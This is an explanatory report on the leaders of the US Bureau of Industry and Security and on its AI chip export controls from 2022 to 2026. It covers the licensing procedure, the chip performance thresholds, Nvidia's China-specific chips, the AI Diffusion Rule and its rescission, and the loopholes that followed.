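# Heads of the US Bureau of Industry and Security and the AI chip export controls, 2022–2026

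## What the bureau does and who has run it since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. These include machine tools, lasers, chemicals and thermal cameras, and for decades few people outside exporting industries paid the bureau much attention. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since then its officials have decided which AI chips American companies may sell abroad, to whom and on what terms. Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, has gained or lost billions of dollars in sales because of their decisions.

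An under secretary of commerce heads the bureau. Two people have held the post since 2022: Alan Estevez under President Joe Biden and Jeffrey Kessler under President Donald Trump. Below the under secretary, the assistant secretary for export administration runs rule-writing and licensing. Thea Kendler held that job under Estevez. A second assistant secretary runs enforcement, including the agents who investigate smuggling. The Senate confirmed David Peters for that post during Kessler's term, Manufacturing Dive reported.

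Congress created the under secretary's post in 1985 to separate export control from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce office that promotes American exports. But both offices still report to the secretary of commerce, whose department exists largely to help American companies sell goods and services.

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal limit on sending something abroad. BIS's controls cover hardware, software and technical know-how, and they still apply after an item leaves the country, so a buyer in Singapore who resells a controlled American machine to a firm in China may also need US permission. The rules are set out in the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List, a list of sensitive items described by their technical characteristics. Most American products are not on the list and can go to most places without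 a BIS license. Weapons fall under a separate State Department system, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions.

The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, the government should restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms US security, but only after considering the cost to the American economy. Nearly every argument about AI chips is about how much weight to give security and how much to give the economy.

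Congress also exempted BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires other agencies to publish a draft rule and take comments before acting. BIS can therefore put a rule into effect first and take comments afterwards, using what is called an interim final rule, as it did with the October 2022 and October 2023 chip rules. The exemption also blocks most lawsuits against BIS rules, so a company that objects to a control usually has to persuade officials or their superiors to change it.

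Suppose a US company wants to sell AI processors to a cloud-computing firm in Shenzhen. It first finds the Control List entry that describes its chip, then checks whether chips under that entry need a license from BIS to be exported to China. If they do, the company files an application that names the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to check the application and send it to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which each have thirty days to recommend approval or refusal. Defense looks at what a foreign military could do with the chip, State looks at relations with other governments, and Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, has the expertise on nuclear uses.

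The four departments often agree. When they don't, the case goes to an Operating Committee of working-level officials. The committee's chair, who comes from Commerce, makes the decision. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The assistant secretary for export administration chairs that committee, a role listed among Thea Kendler's duties in the Bureau of Industry and Security's official biography. The advisory committee decides by majority vote, so Commerce can be outvoted. The next appeal goes to a board of cabinet secretaries chaired by the commerce secretary, and the last goes to the president.

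Under the rules, the whole process takes at most ninety days, not counting pauses while BIS waits for the applicant, but many applications have taken longer. By June 2026, a bipartisan bill on licensing, the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act, was before the Senate. It would set up technical advisory committees, among other changes, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026).

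### The tools that recur

US policy on exports to China depends more on how officials judge license applications than on the license requirement itself. The regulations set a review standard for each control. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, and many companies don't bother to apply. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review standard, without changing the license requirement.

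BIS can restrict exports by destination, use or customer. It sorts countries into groups, and the chip rules rely on Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Its main tool for restricting sales to particular customers is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which specified exports require a license, often including items that anyone else in the same country could buy without one. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019.

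Any list of names has a weakness, because the owners of a listed company can set up a new one under a different name within weeks. Diversion exploits this weakness by legally exporting a chip from the United States to a permitted buyer and then passing it to a prohibited one.

Chips posed a further problem because most advanced ones never enter the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan for designers all over the world. An ordinary export control would not cover a chip designed by a Chinese company, made by TSMC and shipped from Taiwan to China. The foreign direct product rule can extend US controls to such chips because TSMC's factories depend on American machines and design software. If a chip also meets the rule's conditions about its type, destination or buyer, TSMC needs a US license. BIS used a version of the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

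The rule reaches very far, but it works only as long as foreign factories need American tools. Each use also gives foreign firms a reason to look for other suppliers, so even officials who like the rule prefer that the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the remaining equipment, adopt their own controls.

BIS's quickest tool is a letter telling one company that it now needs a license to export certain products to certain destinations. Officials can send one if they see an unacceptable risk in a particular trade, and the requirement binds the company as soon as it receives the letter. BIS need not publish anything, and competitors that don't get a letter can go on selling. Outsiders usually learn of these letters when a listed company has to warn its shareholders, as Nvidia did in August 2022 over its A100 and H100 chips, some weeks before BIS issued a public rule. The speed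 is useful in regulating a fast-moving industry, but it also means that a handful of officials can privately stop a product line worth billions without publishing reasons that others could dispute.

### Estevez, Kendler and Kessler

When the Senate confirmed Alan Estevez on March 31, 2022, BIS had gone without a confirmed head since Mira Ricardel left in 2018. Estevez took office on April 19, 2022 and served until the Biden administration ended on January 20, 2025. He knew how a military acquires technology, but export licensing was not his field. He had spent 36 years in defense and logistics. Starting in 1981, he worked for the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and from 2011 to 2013 he was assistant secretary of defense for logistics and materiel readiness, the official responsible for keeping the forces supplied and their equipment in repair. He then became second-in-command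 of the Pentagon's buying arm, and later a consultant at Deloitte.

President Biden sent Kendler's nomination to the Senate on July 29, 2021, to succeed Richard Ashooh, according to the White House's *Nomination Sent to the Senate* (2021). The Senate confirmed her unanimously. From 2004 to 2014 she had been a lawyer in BIS's counsel's office, where she advised both the licensing and enforcement sides. She then joined the Justice Department's National Security Division and prosecuted cases that touched on strategic trade controls. According to her BIS biography, she also studied Chinese, Japanese and Russian. In October 2022 she and a Pentagon logistician were running the bureau.

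Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, had been a partner at the law firm WilmerHale and, from April 2019 to January 2021, assistant secretary of commerce for enforcement and compliance in Trump's first term. That office investigates whether foreign goods enter the United States at unfairly low or subsidized prices and sets duties on them, so his earlier government work concerned imports rather than exports. The Senate received his nomination on February 3, 2025. On March 13 it voted 54–45 to close debate, according to congress.wiki, and confirmed him the same day. He took office on March 20. The Senate had confirmed Estevez in 2022 without a dissenting vote, but some of the difference reflects how partisan confirmations in general had become, so it is weak evidence of how senators viewed export controls.

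### The post that Kendler left

Kessler got his job within two months of Trump's inauguration, but filling the one beneath him took far longer. Trump first chose Landon Heid to succeed Kendler. The Senate Banking Committee, which handles BIS nominations, approved Heid on May 6, 2025 in a 13–11 party-line vote, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that Heid would not rule out lifting controls. The nomination reached the full Senate's calendar but went no further. Trump withdrew it, according to congress.wiki's *PN25-17*.

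The next nominee was Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, who appeared at a Senate hearing on July 23, 2026. By then, the bureau had gone without a confirmed assistant secretary for export administration for the year and a half since the Biden administration ended. In *Opening Statement of Abby Warren* (2026), she said she was deputy general counsel for AI and technology and described her earlier work in the Senate and the federal courts. She argued that fast-moving technology and global supply chains call for effective rules that can change quickly and that the United States develops with friendly governments.

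IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026) describes senators' questions to Abby Warren. Catherine Cortez Masto worried that looser rules on advanced chips would speed up China's AI work. Warren replied that as an attorney "I go back to the statute", and that controls should apply where there are significant national security concerns, with attention to their economic effect. Her answer was close to a paraphrase of the 2018 act. Jack Reed asked about reports that Chinese-owned companies had imported Nvidia and AMD chips through a loophole before BIS closed it. Warren said she was not aware of one, and promised to review the rules and work with the enforcement side. Chris Van Hollen asked about the recent easing of restrictions on the United Arab Emirates and reports that career officials feared links between the Emirati company G42 and China. Warren said she was not aware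 of specific concerns there either, but that she valued the career staff's expertise.

She committed to enforcing the existing rules and keeping them up to date, but her answers show little of the toughness suggested by the headline. Nominees tend to answer cautiously, and none of this shows how she would vote in a dispute between Commerce and Defense.

By mid-November 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* no longer listed her among the Banking Committee's pending nominations. A name comes off that list when the committee sends the nomination to the full Senate, but also when the Senate returns it or the president withdraws it, so the missing name does not show whether she has the job.

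A vacancy of this kind does not stop licensing. Federal law allows another official to act in the post for a limited time, and BIS has done this before. *Assistant Secretary for Export Administration*, a vacancy record from GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists Matthew Borman as the acting assistant secretary before Kendler. An acting official can chair the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and put proposals to the other departments, but lacks standing because the Defense Department's representative knows that the official may be gone in a few months.

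### Above the under secretary

The 2018 act gives its powers to the president and the secretary of commerce, and the under secretary exercises them on the secretary's behalf. Estevez served under Secretary Gina Raimondo, and Kessler has served under Howard Lutnick. In late 2026, senators asked Lutnick, as Kessler's superior, to explain the controls on Nvidia's sales to China. He agreed to appear before the Banking Committee and then, according to Senator John Kennedy, refused. Zimmermann reported the dispute in *Lutnick refusing to testify before Senate banking committee* (2026).

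The White House can also make chip decisions itself rather than leave them to the department. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and BIS wrote the rule afterwards.

Under Biden, the White House worked more quietly and got involved in technical details that might have been left to engineers. Estevez has described Sunday phone calls with the commerce secretary and the national security adviser about a single chip parameter. One such number can determine whether a product worth billions of dollars is legal to sell in China, which helps explain why senior officials spent weekends on it. Their involvement also makes it harder to tell which of them was responsible for the resulting rule.

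## The October 2022 and October 2023 chip rules under Estevez and Kendler

Estevez had been in office for less than six months when BIS released its first AI chip rule, on October 7, 2022. The rule applied to every buyer in China, civilian or military. Until then, the government had mostly tried to keep advanced American chips away from particular Chinese organizations, with poor results. In 2015 it barred Intel from selling its best processors to the National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the Chinese military. The university got them anyway through shell companies, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen's October 2022 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

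### What the 2022 rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered the fastest AI chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and the work of Americans in Chinese chip plants. It required a license to export the chips, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial. The foreign direct product rule extended these restrictions to chips made abroad.

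BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A seller who knew that chips or computers would go into such a machine in China needed a license, even for chips too slow to fall under the AI chip limits. BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers and the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii.

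The chipmaking controls covered plants making more advanced memory chips or processors at 14 nanometers or below, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. BIS would presumptively refuse applications to supply equipment to Chinese-owned plants of this kind, but would judge applications case by case for plants in China owned by American or allied companies. It also restricted the parts that Chinese firms would need to build their own chipmaking machines.

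The fourth part, which surprised people most, required "US persons" to get a license before helping an advanced Chinese plant, even if the equipment involved had no American content. The term covered citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone inside the United States. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip firms were US citizens and had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship or residence. At a public briefing six days after the rule's release, Kendler (2022) faced more than 100 written questions. BIS later explained that the requirement applied to people who authorize, deliver or service equipment for these plants, and that clerical staff were exempt.

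### The first chip test and how Nvidia passed it

The 2022 rule required a license for a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in both directions combined.

BIS included the second condition, on the speed of the links between chips, because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave the processors idle. A powerful chip with slow links might be meant for a games console, and BIS did not want to ban such chips.

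Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions. Nvidia's datasheet lists its speed on 16-bit numbers as 312 trillion operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the rule's threshold. (The datasheet also lists double that speed for calculations that skip zeros, but the higher figure doesn't count under the rule.) The chip's links run at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold.

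A chip needed a license only if it reached both the processing limit and the link-speed limit, so Nvidia slowed the links. It released the A800, which has the A100's processor but links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It then did the same to its next and much faster chip, the H100, and sold the result in China as the H800. The H800 scores about 15,800 on the processing measure, more than three times the limit, but it needed no license because its links also run at 400 gigabytes a second.

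### The October 2023 rewrite

On October 17, 2023, BIS released a new chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the new chip rule dropped the link-speed condition, which Nvidia had designed its China chips around.

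The new rule also cleaned up the speed measure. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry. BIS settled on the multiply-accumulate, the step of multiplying two numbers and adding a third that makes up most AI computation, and defined total processing performance (TPP) as:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The 2 is there because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The A100's score therefore stays at 4,992.

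BIS then added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Without it, a company could have bought more small chips, each below the TPP limit, and combined them. The A100 measures 826 square millimeters, according to Nvidia, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. Half of an A100 would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density.

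A data-center chip falls into the upper tier of the 2023 rule if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It then needs a license for China, under a presumption of denial. The lower tier has densities below 5.92 and takes in chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

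For lower-tier chips, a seller could notify BIS before shipping to China and perhaps avoid a full license application. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier's first threshold. To stay below the second threshold, a chip with that TPP has to be larger than 740 square millimeters. The H20 meets this requirement because it uses the H100's die, which measures about 814 square millimeters, with much of its computing power disabled.

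| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 chip test | 2023 chip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License needed | License needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No license | License needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 19 | No license | License needed |
| H20 | about 2,368 | 900 | about 2.9 | No license | No license |

Because link speed was no longer tested, Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100 had, along with fast memory, which neither rule measured. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model and less for training one, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

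The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to more countries, after BIS had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. BIS would normally approve applications for exports to these countries unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another arms-embargoed country.

Estevez later admitted that the first test had been wrong, in an interview with Allen that CSIS published as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. (The transcript is dated January 14, 2024, but he discusses a rule that BIS issued the day before the interview, in January 2025.) He said he had never made a semiconductor and hardly anyone on his team had either. They found the mistake by talking to chip engineers in Commerce's manufacturing subsidy office, AI companies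 such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and chip designers including Nvidia.

When companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. But because of a flaw in its test for restricted chips, those buyers could still legally buy A800s and H800s for about a year.

By 2024, Chinese plants were exploiting another gap in the controls by making fairly advanced chips with older machines, repeating steps that newer machines do once. This is slow and wastes many chips, but a subsidized plant can afford it. On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List. Estevez said that 120 of them were Chinese toolmakers and that the aim was to deny them the components for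 copying American machines.

### How Estevez and Kendler explained the controls

Three weeks after the first rule, Estevez defended it at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). He described the rule as a narrow measure against the chips most useful for weapons, sensors and surveillance, and said China could still make older chips for washing machines and car airbags. The rule reflected a policy change that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had announced the month before. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chip technology, but now wanted as large a lead as possible.

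Kendler explained more fully why the rule covered civilian buyers. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), her remarks to BIS's technical advisory committee on November 2, she pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology is also supposed to serve the armed forces. If the state deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military uses, an exporter can't reliably tell a harmless customer from a military one. She added that China used advanced computing to silence dissent and commit human rights abuses.

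BIS's evidence for this was more specific on supercomputers than on military AI. The defense university had used American processors in two named machines that the government believed were used for nuclear weapons work. On military AI, BIS mostly listed possible uses, such as faster planning and jamming. One company told BIS that Chinese weapons mainly run on older chips made in China, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that this was true of some weapons but said that hypersonic missiles and the computers used to design advanced weapons were different.

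Kendler also said the rule rested on security and foreign policy, "not economic considerations", and Estevez said he did not balance trade against national security. These claims are hard to reconcile with the 2018 act's instruction to weigh the economic cost, and they were probably overstated. By January 2025 Estevez was describing a tightrope, because a control that hurt American companies badly enough to slow their innovation would itself be a security risk.

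At CNAS, Estevez was also asked whether the limit on chips would rise as technology improved. He said he expected it to stay the same, but BIS lowered it a year later.

### Acting before the allies

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had agreed to matching controls on chipmaking equipment when BIS acted. American companies warned that Chinese buyers would switch to foreign suppliers, and US officials acknowledged at the time that US controls alone would lose their effect.

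Estevez replied that allies had wanted to see the United States accept some losses first, and he called the rule a "down payment". He also said that about eleven of the controlled tools had no foreign competitor, which gave him time to negotiate. When asked why he hadn't waited a little longer, he said that BIS issued the rule because it was ready.

Japan and the Netherlands partly followed the United States. Biden met their prime ministers in January 2023, and Japan's new controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. Some of their terms were looser. American companies could not service advanced machines in Chinese plants, for instance, but Dutch and Japanese companies still could. Estevez said in a 2026 interview with The Wire China that the result was close to parity and that the allies had agreed to stop major repairs, which mattered more to him than routine maintenance.

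He also said that some governments had preferred Washington to use the foreign direct product rule on their companies, because then they could blame the Americans. But he opposed a bill in Congress that would apply the rule across the board to chipmaking equipment, because it would take away his successors' room to negotiate.

Going first gave China more time to stockpile chipmaking equipment with every month before the allies joined, a drawback that is harder to measure. Allen reported in 2022 that China was already buying far beyond its expected needs in anticipation of controls. Waiting for the allies would also have given China time, with no guarantee of a deal.

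### Lost revenue and research

US companies accounted for about half of the world's chip sales in 2022, and China was the largest single market. Those sales help pay for the next generation of chips, so the companies argued that the controls would weaken American research.

The officials never answered this argument very well. In 2023 BIS said that it valued trade with China and had kept the controls as focused as possible. In 2026 Estevez quoted Raimondo's line that "Democracy is good for business", which doesn't address the argument.

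Later events supported his position better than his reply did. Nvidia had more to lose than any other chip designer, yet it became the world's most valuable company while the controls were in force. Demand elsewhere was so great that losing part of the Chinese market did not leave it short of money. Nvidia's success is weaker evidence about the makers of chipmaking equipment. One of them, Lam Research, warned within weeks of the 2022 rule that its sales in China would fall significantly.

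### Whether the controls slow China or spur it

The most serious objection is that the ban helped Chinese chip designers by protecting them from Nvidia's competition in their home market. Before 2022 they struggled to win customers at home because Nvidia's chips were better and programmers already knew its software. By one estimate Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Without customers, the Chinese firms could not grow large enough to catch up.

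Allen accepted this reasoning only for a ban on chips alone. The October rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and the parts needed to build those machines. A Chinese designer might therefore gain many customers but have nowhere to mass-produce its chips. If Allen is right, the equipment controls matter more in the long run than the chip limits, which get most of the attention.

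Others doubted that the equipment controls would hold. Peter Wennink, then head of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, had predicted in 2021 that export controls would push China into making everything itself within fifteen years. Wennink had a commercial interest in selling machines, and fifteen years is a long time in this industry. Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, expected a delay of two to five years.

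Estevez answered that China had already decided on self-sufficiency in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025. In January 2025 he said that nothing BIS was doing had sped this up. The plan shows that the drive began before the controls, but this doesn't rule out the controls having added to it. BIS had been more careful in 2023, when it wrote that the rules might give Chinese suppliers an opening. Estevez also allowed that the controls had probably confirmed to Beijing that it was on the right path. His case would be stronger if he granted that the controls gave China an extra push and argued that the lack of machines holds it back more.

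The limited evidence on output supports that version. In the same conversation, Allen said that SMIC was making fewer than 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month for Huawei's AI chips, and that only 20 percent of the chips worked. His figures date from late 2024 and are secondhand, from someone in touch with Huawei's suppliers. Estevez said in 2026 that China still could not match American chips and had to link larger numbers of weaker ones, which cost more and used more power. He added that he no longer saw the intelligence he had seen in office.

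### DeepSeek and the time limit

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled some of the best American ones. It had trained the model on about 2,000 H800s. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed.

The H800 was legal to export under the 2022 test only because its links to other chips were slower. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work with those links, which is good evidence that the test was a weak barrier. Because DeepSeek had advanced American chips, its results are poor evidence that Chinese companies can do without them. Its chief executive said that export controls on chips were the company's biggest problem, ahead of money or staff.

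In April 2026 Huawei announced that DeepSeek's newest model had been adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips, but some reports suggested that DeepSeek had trained it on restricted Nvidia chips. Estevez thought the Huawei chips were being used more for running the model than for training it. If so, China has made more progress in replacing Nvidia chips for inference than for training.

The Wire China's interviewer suggested to Estevez that Chinese AI companies were by some measures level with American ones, and in any case not years behind. He did not dispute it. He said BIS had never expected a huge gap and had only aimed to keep it as wide as possible. Export controls, he said, were meant to slow a rival down and would lose their effect over time. In 2025 he had compared himself to a man who has to keep running down an alley while throwing garbage cans behind him.

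On this view, a control should end once China can make a product as good as the one the control restricts. Estevez judged in 2026 that China had not reached that point in advanced chips, and certainly not in the equipment to make them. He would have kept the limits unchanged.

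## The AI Diffusion Rule, its rescission and the November 2026 replacement

The 2022 and 2023 rules covered China and some of the countries through which chips could reach it. In most of the world, buyers without a Chinese parent company could still get American AI chips without a license. On January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send the most powerful chips to any country, with a long list of exceptions. BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days from publication to comply with most of it.

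On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused apparently unintended problems.

### Tiers, caps and allowances

BIS sorted the world into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could generally keep buying chips at home without applying for a license. Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, including China, where BIS kept its existing restrictions. Tier 2 was everyone else, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and included Poland, Israel, India and Brazil.

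A Tier 2 buyer's route to chips depended on how many it wanted. BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed from the 2023 rule, and an Nvidia H100 scores about 15,824. Each buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s

Above that, the seller needed a license, and the chips counted toward a cap for the buyer's country. BIS would normally approve applications until the country's total reached 790 million TPP, a figure meant to last through 2027:

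790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government could double its cap, to roughly 100,000 chips, by signing an agreement with the United States. BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, so each cap would allow fewer chips as chips got faster. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a cap of 790 million TPP would allow about 22,000 of them.

Large data centers needed more than this, so BIS offered to approve their operators instead of licensing each shipment. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A company headquartered in Tier 1, such as Microsoft, could apply once and then build in many countries, but could put no more than 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country, such as Malaysia. It also had to keep at least three quarters of its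 computing power in Tier 1 countries, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. A company headquartered in Tier 2 could get approval for a particular country and buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips there over two years, more than six times the ordinary country cap.

To qualify, operators had to protect their buildings and networks to US government standards, vet their staff and report regularly to BIS. A Polish company could buy 1,500 H100s without a license but needed one for 5,000, and to get 100,000 it had to run its data center on terms set by the US government.

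The last part of the rule concerned model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so chip limits achieve less if a rival can get the weights. BIS required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies in Tier 1 countries. It exempted weights that a developer had already published.

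### The arguments over a worldwide rule

The Biden administration had two concerns. The first was that Chinese companies were getting chips through third countries, and buyers could evade a control on named countries by setting up in another. A cap on every country outside a trusted group would limit how many chips could be diverted, whether or not BIS caught each diversion. The administration also worried that American companies would build their largest data centers wherever electricity and capital were cheapest, particularly in the Gulf, and leave the most capable AI systems in places where the United States had little say over security. It could use the licenses to negotiate for better security. Estevez defended the rule the day after BIS released it and again, with reservations, in 2026.

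Nvidia objected immediately. It argued that the rule would regulate ordinary commercial computing worldwide, and that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to other suppliers. In early 2025 those customers had few alternatives, since Chinese companies could barely supply their own market. The argument about losing customers is stronger over a decade than over the two or three years for which BIS had set its caps.

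Partner countries objected instead to the public ranking of allies, which was bound to cause offense whatever the caps were. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 2, including Poland and Portugal, which are also NATO allies. Most of these countries needed far fewer than 50,000 H100s. The caps mattered more to governments with very large plans, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India.

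Kessler took up both complaints when BIS announced the rescission. He called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. BIS also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", in a passage quoted by Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company. Kessler promised to replace the rule but did not otherwise explain how BIS would deal with diversion through third countries.

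BIS published new guidance the same day. It listed signs of diversion for exporters to watch for and, according to the trade law firm ST&R's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, warned about the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models. A foreign company that trained models for a Chinese customer could be added to the Entity List if the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the company had broken no export rule. This was an early attempt to address rented computing, but it depended on how a model might be used, which a data center operator often can't know.

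### Rescission by press release

An agency normally repeals a regulation by issuing another one, but BIS had issued only a press release. Its wording varied between versions in a way that later mattered. Commerce had "announced" the rescission in one version and "initiated" it in another.

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. The office announced on March 13 that BIS had withdrawn the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier government agenda had described the project as a partial repeal of the Diffusion Rule, to be followed by a simpler framework.

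Two months later GAO, Congress's audit agency, ruled on the press release's legal effect in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce argued that it had only begun the repeal and that its instruction not to enforce the rule was an internal matter. GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished, so the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. But it found that the blanket non-enforcement policy was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because it changed what every exporter had to do. Commerce should therefore have submitted the policy to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it took effect.

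The law required exporters to get licenses that BIS had said it did not want. In practice, most exporters could ignore this requirement, since BIS was very unlikely to prosecute people for following its own announcement. The difficulty was with older controls that BIS had rewritten when it added the Diffusion Rule to the regulations.

### Chinese-owned companies abroad

Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was. Selling to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, for example, required a license just as selling to its parent in Beijing did. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule replaced this requirement with a worldwide one that also covered Chinese subsidiaries. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was no longer clear that any rule covered those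 subsidiaries.

At the end of May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington, claiming that Chinese companies could now buy the best American chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS responded on May 31 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that sellers still needed a license for these sales. According to the guidance, the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, and BIS's promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it.

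By BIS's account, there had been no gap, but other administration officials were less sure. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described a week of internal argument over whether the 2025 decision had let companies ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore without a license.

BIS's reading is possible but strained. The paragraph it cited as the source of the requirement was one it had rewritten in the Diffusion Rule, so it was enforcing only part of that paragraph, and for a year it had not told exporters which part. It also let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define the term, and it read the passage as relief for operators that had obtained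 chips contrary to the guidance. BIS would have had little need to offer that relief if everyone had understood the requirement all along.

### The foundry gap

The second rule affected was about chip factories. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a part made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei had been under a strict US ban since 2020. TSMC had made about $500 million worth of wafers for a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

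BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, published the day after the Diffusion Rule as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025). Previously, a customer could lie to the factory about what a chip was for. The new rule required factories to presume that any processor made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below was a restricted AI chip. BIS (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption: the designer was on an approved list, an approved packaging company handled the chip, or the factory had checked the designer against set criteria.

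But the presumption only determines how the factory must classify the chip. A separate requirement determines whether a chip in that class needs a license for a country such as Malaysia, and for most countries that was the worldwide requirement in the Diffusion Rule. In a letter to Kessler dated July 17, 2026, and published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the part that made it work. A factory might correctly presume that a chip was an AI chip and then ship it to an unknown company in Malaysia without applying for a license.
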